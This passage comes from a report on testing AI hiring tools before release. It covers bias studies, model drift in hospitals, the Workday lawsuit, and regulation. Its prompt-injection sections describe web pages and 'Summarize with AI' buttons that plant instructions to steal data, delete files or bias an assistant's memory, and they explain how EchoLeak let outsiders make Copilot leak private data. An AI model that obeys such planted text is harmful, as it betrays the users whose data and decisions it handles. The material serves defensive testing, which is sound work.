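A correspondence test would not have helped either, because the models received only game results and there was no name to swap. An employer with a résumé assistant is better placed than pymetrics was, because it can run the assistant on past applicants for the same job before release.

Only 40% of applicants in the study stated their race, and 974 of the 1,746 positions had too few Black applicants on record to test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the harm. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6% if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

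The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law or that a fairer model was available. The data end in 2022 and come from game-based assessments, so the 10.6% is not an estimate for language models that read résumés. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

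### Rejection by every employer

Because one vendor served 156 employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also follow people across applications. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got no recommendations.

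This is partly because pymetrics stored a person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so models that gave similar weight to the same traits would reject the same person repeatedly. In some cases the employers used the same model, since 42 models served more than one employer.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in ordinary hiring, using the 83,000 invented applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company rejected was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor, because Kline and colleagues had designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one may be rejected everywhere even if every employer judges separately.

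The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, which produced usable results for 939 people. Even the least successful person got 52 recommendations. But when the simulation limited people to jobs connected with their real applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

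An employer could not find this harm in its own tests, because it depends on which models other employers use. The employer could ask the vendor how many competing employers use the same model. It could also have recruiters read some of the rejected applications, so that someone the model always scores low has a chance with at least one employer.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

The best-known case of drift in use comes from American hospitals in 2020. Many used the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case:

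| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That alone could explain a higher share of patients with an alert, but not a 43% rise in the number of alerts while the number of patients fell by 35%. The new COVID-19 patients must have been setting off alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right, so the study shows a sudden change in the model's output and the staff's workload, but does not show whether the model became less accurate.

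No backtest could have included COVID-19 before the disease existed, but a hospital could prepare a way to notice the change and give someone the authority to act on it. The University of Michigan paused the alerts within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained that there were too many.

Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but it still produced many false alarms. The study therefore recommends that each hospital test the model locally.

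### A risk score for five million veterans

A longer record comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which scores more than five million patients for their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. The current version of the score at the time came into use in January 2019, after training on data from 2016. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated it for every year from 2016 to 2020, using 27.8 million observations. They treated the top 10% of scores as high risk. For every 10,000 veterans, the results were:

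| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, and went into hospital or died | 182 | 142 |
| High risk, but did neither | 817 | 857 |
| Not high risk, but went into hospital or died | 194 | 154 |
| Classified correctly | 8,987 | 8,987 |
| Share of high-risk veterans correctly flagged | 18% | 14% |

Overall accuracy did not change and the AUC was stable, so an administrator who watched only those two figures would have seen no drift. But the group that doctors considered high risk contained more and more people who were not, with about 18,000 more false positives nationwide in the final year than in the first. The administration also used the group to track whether its sickest patients received palliative care. Among high-risk veterans who did receive it, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69% between 2018 and 2020.

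Most of this follows from label shift. The share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the score still put a tenth of veterans in the high-risk group. It identified 48% of the serious cases in both years, so the fall in serious cases alone would have cut the share of flags that were correct from 18% to about 14%. This may be why Kolla and colleagues could not reduce the drift by retraining the model without the inputs that had changed most, such as the number of clinic visits.

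Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the scores from 2016 and those from 2018, so a backtest before release would have been reassuring. For the scores from December 2019, within a year of release, the share of correct flags had fallen to 15.7%. They associate the decline mainly with the pandemic. They recalculated the scores afterwards and included hospital patients whom the live system skipped, so doctors did not see exactly these results.

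### Four clinical models after release

Drift can occur without a pandemic. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months and compared their performance with the test results that had justified their release. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The study measured AUC and the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% would mean an actual risk of about 83%, and a predicted 10% would mean about 17%.

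| Model | AUC: before release, first six months, later | Calibration slope: same periods |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

All four got worse after meeting their release criteria. In the first two, the models still ranked patients almost as well as before during the first six months, but their risk estimates were already inaccurate. Like GPT-5 Mini's stricter grading, these errors matter most to an employer that uses a fixed cut-off score.

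Missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran, were more closely linked to the decline than changes in the patients' demographics, which had little to do with it. The link is useful because an organisation can count missing inputs immediately, whereas the correct answers took up to eight weeks to arrive. For the résumé assistant, the equivalent would be a count of files that the software could not read or that lacked a work history.

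The link does not prove that missing inputs caused the decline. The study also has a single author, Kopanitsa, covers one organisation and does not identify the models. It excluded models that their owners had retrained or adjusted, so it shows only what happens to unmaintained models. By contrast, the veterans' score showed no significant drift when Kolla and colleagues recalculated it for 2016 to 2018, before its release, so decay within months is worth checking for but does not always happen.

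### Injections on the open web

Field evidence on prompt injection is much more limited. In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious text belonged on its page, and people reviewed the results.

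Much of what remained consisted of pranks, requests to summarise a page in a certain way, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. One page contained text meant to lure AI systems to another page that never finished loading. A few texts were attempts to steal data, and some contained instructions for the reader's AI assistant to delete all the files on the computer. Google thought these were mostly the work of individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and saw little sign of the advanced methods that security researchers had published.

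Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies intended to plant a lasting preference in an assistant's memory. Typically, a website offered a button marked "Summarize with AI". The button opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, asking it to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were legitimate businesses, and ready-made software for adding such buttons was freely available.

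The table sets these searches beside the résumé study by Zhang and colleagues:

| Search | What it found | How much was harmful | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, web pages | No total published | A small number aimed at data theft, some at deleting files | Not measured |
| Microsoft, links in email | 50 prompts from 31 companies | All promotional | No rate published |
| Zhang and colleagues, 196,682 résumés | Hidden text in about 1% | Mostly keywords and invented experience | Not measured |

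### Why attempts do not give a success rate

An employer would most like to fill in the last column, but counting planted texts is not enough, because the number of successful attacks depends on how often AI systems read each text and how often they follow its instructions. For example, if assistants open a single page 100,000 times and follow its instructions 0.1% of the time, that page causes 100 successful attacks. Microsoft reports that the effect of the prompts varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

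Google found 32% more malicious texts in February 2026 than in November 2025, but this increase is hard to interpret. Without the totals, nobody can tell whether the count rose from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, and a larger one would contain more malicious pages even if they had not become more common.

The searches probably missed the most dangerous attacks. Google looked for known phrases, and its archive leaves out most social media. An attacker who wants one company's data would email the malicious instructions to that company rather than publish them. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because AI systems can now do more and attackers can use them to automate their work.

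These reports are still useful for choosing what to test. The competitions and benchmarks mostly test whether a skilled attacker can make an agent do something harmful, while the people in these searches mostly wanted to promote themselves, as job applicants do. Microsoft's examples also suggest a test that an employer might not think of. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, an applicant could plant text in a résumé telling it to remember a certain college as the best source of engineers, which would affect every later candidate. Testers should therefore check the scores of later applicants as well as that of the applicant who planted the text.

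### Why field data is rare

The pymetrics study was possible because the company agreed to share its records. The contract allowed the company to remove confidential information from the paper but not to veto the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that the result will discourage other vendors from sharing their records, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. Even a willing vendor may lack data on applicants' race, since employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it.

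To study drift, researchers need to know what happened to everyone the model scored. A national health service can find out who later went into hospital, but an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. For prompt injection, the evidence of successful attacks is in private logs. Victims may not notice an attack, and those that do have little reason to publish it.

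Field data can also take years to be published. Bommasani and colleagues published in 2026 on decisions made up to 2022, and the veterans' study appeared four years after its last observations. An employer using a hosted model may have gone through several versions of it in that time.

It can avoid some of this delay by keeping its own records from the first day of use. For each application, it would store the job, the score, the exact model version and the final decision. It would also store any information on race or sex that the applicant volunteers, but where the assistant cannot read it. Without a record of the job, it could only calculate a ratio pooled across jobs, like the one that hid the gaps at pymetrics.

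## Three cases in detail: a lawsuit, a security flaw and a service fault

Few vendors open their records to researchers as pymetrics did, so much of what outsiders know about failures comes from individual cases. A lawsuit over hiring software, a security flaw in an office assistant and a month of faults in a hosted model show how bias, prompt injection and drift are discovered, and what earlier testing might have found.

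### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs also argue that the mention of Morehouse College on his résumé could have indicated his race.

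Workday does not employ the people its customers reject, so Mobley first had to show that discrimination law applied to the company. The legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed his complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an "employment agency". He then also argued that Workday acts as the employers' agent. The EEOC urged the court to let the case continue, but GovExec's *EEOC says HR software company Workday should face bias claims in lawsuit* (2024) notes that the EEOC took no position on whether his claims were true.

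In July 2024 Lin again rejected the employment agency theory but accepted the agent theory, according to the legal news site Mondaq. She reasoned that a company would not be liable for supplying a spreadsheet that an employer used to sort applicants by age. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, did more than apply the employer's criteria, because it recommended some applicants and rejected others. She has also rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the claim that its tools have a disparate impact.

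In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a *collective action*, a lawsuit that other people can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI has scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 but not recommended. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applied a standard close to plausibility, and its only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify possible members. More than 15,000 people have joined.

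Lin ruled in March 2026 that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, HR Dive (2026) reports. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs revise them. On 22 June she allowed the revised California claims to proceed, even for applicants outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its Californian headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also kept the claim that the software can penalise signs of disability, such as gaps in employment.

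The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to represent much larger groups of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

| Issue | The plaintiffs' allegation | Workday's answer | The court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The software takes part in hiring decisions | Its customers make the decisions | Plausible enough for the case to continue |
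| Race, sex and age | Training on existing workforces reproduces their biases | The tools look only at qualifications | No finding of discrimination |
| Disability | Employment gaps act as a proxy | The tools are not trained to use or identify disability | The claim can proceed |
| Who belongs in the age collective | Applicants over 40 whom the AI did not recommend | No evidence that it scored most of those who joined | Preliminary approval, now under challenge |

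### What the Workday evidence can show

Mobley's repeated rejections are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they do not establish the cause. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. If the chance were 2%, about 13% would be. A quick rejection could also result from a simple rule set by the employer, such as requiring a licence, rather than from Workday's AI.

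Workday's evidence has a similar weakness. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's argument that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Those results would fit software that made no difference, but people who join such a lawsuit have usually had little success anywhere, so a biased tool could hardly make their results worse. A better comparison would include all applicants and check whether older ones did worse relative to younger ones at employers that used the feature than at those that did not.

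According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert has not analysed age because the data they obtained do not include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. A vendor that wanted to calculate impact ratios by age before release would lack the same data. Lin suggested graduation years as a substitute for age when she considered how to find and notify older applicants.

Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. A correspondence test could check for the alleged proxies without using anyone's real age or medical history. One disputed feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Testers could submit the same résumé with graduation years of 1988 and 2015, then with and without a two-year career break, and count how often the label changed.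 If the 1988 version consistently received a lower label, testers would have evidence of bias before any employer saw a real score.

The test could still miss a disparity caused by older applicants describing the same skills in different words. Workday also says customers switch on and configure the features themselves, so a satisfactory vendor test would not cover every customer.

The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics assessments. Workday told the court that this connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI, and its November brief does not list the connector among the three disputed features. The gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics are therefore not evidence about those features.

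### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could use prompt injection to make Copilot disclose private data. The attack, which Aim named EchoLeak, was *zero-click*, meaning the victim did not have to do anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim described the flaw publicly in June, on the day Microsoft published its advisory.

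The data at risk included chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing files, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. It added further defences to Copilot.

Neither company found any sign that an attacker had used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting it "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government-backed register of security flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The score rates what an attacker could do with the flaw, whether or not anyone has done it. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none"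 but the possible technical impact as "total".

Aim's agreement makes Microsoft's statement somewhat more credible, since a security company would have had a commercial reason to publicise real victims. But victims of a zero-click attack may notice nothing, so the reassurance depends on how reliably an attack would have shown up in the available records.

This kind of attack was already known when the flaw became public. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and noted that Copilot had all three parts of his "lethal trifecta". An organisation considering Copilot could have found this combination by listing what the assistant could read and where its output could go.

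Testers would have needed adaptive attacks on the complete product to find the actual flaw. They could have placed an invented customer record among the private files, sent hostile messages from an outside account and used ordinary code to check every outgoing connection for the record. Replaying old attacks might not have been enough, because EchoLeak extended them. Testing the language model alone would have missed the routes by which Copilot could send data outside.

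Test results also depend on the settings. Windows Central reports that Gruss, an Aim executive, said Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations exposed. A customer that tested only a carefully restricted version would have learned little about the one most employees were using. For the résumé assistant, the employer should run the same test with the permissions it plans to grant, including access to old applications.

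Even good testing by customers would have left them exposed after release, because they could not repair a hosted product themselves and Microsoft's fix came about four months after Aim's report. Limiting the files Copilot could reach would have reduced the possible damage during that time, even if nobody knew about EchoLeak.

### A month of faults in Claude

In August 2025 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the worse answers to three faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

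| Fault | Main period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software sent requests to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Incorrect settings on Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious errors in code |
| A bug in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips | Late August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Some likely tokens vanished from consideration |

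The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server as the first.

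The early complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. Anthropic began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), described two of the faults on 9 September, after the company had fixed them. An employer that relied on those notices would have learned the details more than a month after the first fault began.

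### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers check answers, and tries changes on a small group first. But it says its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark can record a correct final answer even when something went wrong along the way.

A fault that affects few requests also barely changes the average score. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of benchmark questions right, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, chance can easily move the score by 2.5 points, and reliably detecting the fault would take roughly half a million questions. If 16% of requests went there, the average would fall by 3.2 points, which a test run during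 the worst hour might detect.

Other problems slowed the investigation. The three faults produced different symptoms on different services, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers.

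The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a temporary fix. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the system could rank different tokens highest. In August engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the temporary fix, which they thought they no longer needed. The temporary fix had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. That method occasionally gave completely wrong results, but only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together.

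Each fault called for a different test. A simple check for unexpected characters could have caught many of the corrupted answers, and Anthropic has since added one to its release process. Engineers could have tested for the compiler bug by comparing the fast method with an exact one on the same inputs, under the range of loads that real users create. The routing fault was harder to catch before release because the model could work correctly on the right server. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users.

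An employer that approved an assistant using Sonnet 4 in July could not have found these faults before its own release, because they did not yet exist. It could have saved its test results and rerun the same tests later. With 400 test résumés, however, about three would have gone to the wrong server at the initial rate, compared with 64 at the peak. Because related requests tended to stay on one server, a check run as one long conversation could have missed the fault completely or made it seem to affect every request. Separate checks throughout the day would have given a better estimate of how often it occurred.

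The fault's effect on an employer also depended on which service it used. On Amazon Bedrock, which offers Claude through Amazon's cloud, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's Vertex AI the figure was below 0.0004%. A baseline from one service would therefore have been a poor substitute for testing the other, even though the model was the same.

### The failures nobody reports

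Although these cases are detailed, they are weak evidence of how often such problems occur. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers said they used AI in hiring, yet there have been few lawsuits over it. Experts suggest that many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI, and that suing over new technology is difficult. Neither the one lawsuit described here nor the small number overall is therefore good evidence of how common bias is.

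Failures are also more likely to become public if they are large or last long enough for somebody to notice. Anthropic's routing fault had been present for more than three weeks before a change on 29 August multiplied its effects. Without that change, the company might have taken much longer to find it. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic had previously reported faults affecting Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. But two voluntary reports from one company are not enough to estimate a failure rate for hosted models, and a provider that publishes nothing may have had more faults.

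The people who describe a case usually have an interest in it. Workday and the plaintiffs are trying to win a lawsuit, Aim sells protection against attacks like EchoLeak, and Anthropic investigated its own service. Their accounts can still give an employer specific things to test, such as career breaks, outgoing connections and stray characters.

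## What laws, standards and supervisors require before release

As of December 2026, the law requires employers to run very few tests on an AI system before they use it. Many official documents tell organisations to assess a system before use, but they rarely explain how, and hardly any state what result is good enough.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of these documents. Its heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, and the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among them. These duties fall mainly on the "provider", meaning whoever builds the screening system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name, even if another company hosts the model. The provider could be a recruitment software firm, or the employer itself if it built the assistant on a rented model. An employer that buys a finished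 product has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. An employer that releases its assistant today must obey discrimination and data protection law, but not yet the high-risk rules.

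A builder that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the rules start can keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This gives a recruitment firm a reason to release its product early and then leave the design alone. If the company hosting the firm's model replaces it while the firm itself changes nothing, it is unclear whether the exemption still applies. The European Commission's *Recital 128* treats a system as new after any change that may affect its compliance, such as a different software architecture. Replacing the model could well qualify, but the recital does not mention that case.

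Once the rules apply, the risk management requirements in the European Commission's *Article 9* will oblige builders to test their systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The article doesn't specify which metrics or values to use, so one builder might require an impact ratio of 0.8 for each job and another a pooled ratio of 0.7, and both could argue that their choice was appropriate. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, builders of hiring systems assess their own compliance without an outside body, so the same company picks the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and declares that the system has passed. The Commission can bring in outside assessors later if self-assessment works badly.

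The Act's data governance rules require builders to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to prevent and correct them. Many lack the data they need, partly because EU law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health. The omnibus lets builders and deployers use this information to detect and correct bias when no other data, including synthetic data, would be enough. An employer would therefore first have to consider whether a correspondence test with invented names was sufficient. It could argue that such a test can miss gaps between real applicants. The employer may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, but it can calculate impact ratios without sending that data to a hosted model. The omnibus adds that this permission does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

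For drift, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to stay accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. Builders must also monitor it after release. The Commission was going to write a compulsory template for monitoring plans, but the omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Builders of hiring systems will then have three months to use the template before their duties begin.

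Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's outputs. A hidden command in a résumé fits that description, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection or set a test for it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions. The Joint Research Centre (2023), the Commission's scientific service, warned that some high-risk systems using emerging AI may be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement. It thought others could comply by using safeguards outside the model to reduce the risk. Not giving an assistant an email tool is one such safeguard.

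The missing methods should come from *harmonised standards*, technical documents that the EU commissions from European standards bodies. A system that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

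Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. People who find them too weak also have reason to be dissatisfied, because job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

### A prescribed test in New York City

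New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is unusual in prescribing how to calculate bias. An employer may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces a hiring decision unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

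The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue. The audit also leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds on which applicants are suing Workday.

For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules define the selection rate as the share of a group that scores above the median. If the assistant scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each are above the median, the published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 140 are men and 60 are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43. The rules also do not require separate ratios for each job, so an audit can miss a gap like the one that pooling hid at pymetrics. The audit is annual, so a provider could change the model a week later without the employer having to repeat the audit.

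### Colorado's shorter law

In 2024 Colorado went further than New York by passing the first comprehensive state AI law in the US, but it replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops compulsory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News that the original had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

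The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). An employer must tell applicants that it uses a tool like the assistant, and must explain the tool's role within 30 days of rejecting someone. On request, it must also offer, as far as is commercially reasonable, a review by a trained person who does not simply accept the tool's output.

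The law does not require a bias test, but an employer would be unwise to skip one because state discrimination law still applies to decisions the tool influences. Courts will divide liability between the developer and the employer according to fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many industries and gives individuals no right to sue. The exemptions matter less in hiring, because hospitals and insurers still have to follow the law when they recruit. Enforcement looks weak, however. Only the attorney general can act, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Legislators provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

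The law does more about drift. A developer must tell deployers, within a reasonable time, about any update that it knows or should know is likely to materially affect the tool's output. This includes changes to model parameters and default settings, so the duty covers some changes made by the model's provider. But it does not apply to a company that hosts a general-purpose model if the company did not market or contract the model for decisions of this kind. The recruitment software firm would then have to notify the employer of a change that nobody had told the firm about. The duty would probably not have covered Anthropic's faults of August 2025 either, because its engineers did not expect their changes to make answers worse.

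### The executive order on disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The order binds the agencies, but it cannot repeal the 1991 statute in which Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law. Applicants can still sue, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case have done, and states can enforce their own laws.

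The order makes a federal investigation less likely. It also weakens the four-fifths rule, the closest thing American employers have to an official pass mark. If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines, employers can still calculate the ratio and courts can still consider it, but no federal agency will recommend 0.8 as a guide.

### Independent validation in banks

Bank supervisors have been asking companies to check their models the longest. For 15 years the main American document was SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

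The guidance centres on *effective challenge*, a critical review by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. For the résumé assistant, this would mean that someone besides the developer who wrote the system prompt judges the test results and can stop the release. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If a business need is too urgent for that, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until it has been validated.

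The guidance also describes kinds of test, including comparisons of predictions with what later happened and *out-of-time* testing, a form of backtest. A bank should also validate models it buys, even if the seller withholds the code and data. These are good practices for an employer that rents a model, but the guidance leaves each bank to set its own pass marks.

The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it covers a bank's traditional credit score but not a language model that reads the same customer's loan application. The bank is supposed to use its general risk management to decide on suitable controls for the language model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves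 many questions unanswered* (2026) criticises this approach for leaving bankers to sort out the problems of AI agents themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the agencies, announces a forthcoming request for information on the subject.

### Approving changes in advance

A release decision covers the system as it is at the time, and most rules require a new assessment after a big change. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes in advance by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

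The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a maker of sepsis software might plan to retrain it every year on recent patients. It could commit to releasing each new version only if the AUC on the latest cases is at least 0.80 and the software misses no more cases in any age group than before. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

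The EU has a similar exception. Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning after release does not need a new assessment for changes that its builder specified in advance and documented. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how this fits with EU rules on medical devices. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan and can reject it, whereas in the EU a builder that assesses its own hiring system also approves its own plan.

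An employer can use the same idea without a regulator. Before release, it could write down the changes it expects, such as a new system prompt or a move to the next pinned version of the model, along with the tests and limits for each. This would set the pass mark before anyone had a new version to defend. The method works less well for changes the provider makes. A device manufacturer controls its own software, but an employer that rents a model may not know about a change until its monitoring raises an alarm. The plan should treat such a change as unapproved and require the fallback until the changed model has passed the regression suite.

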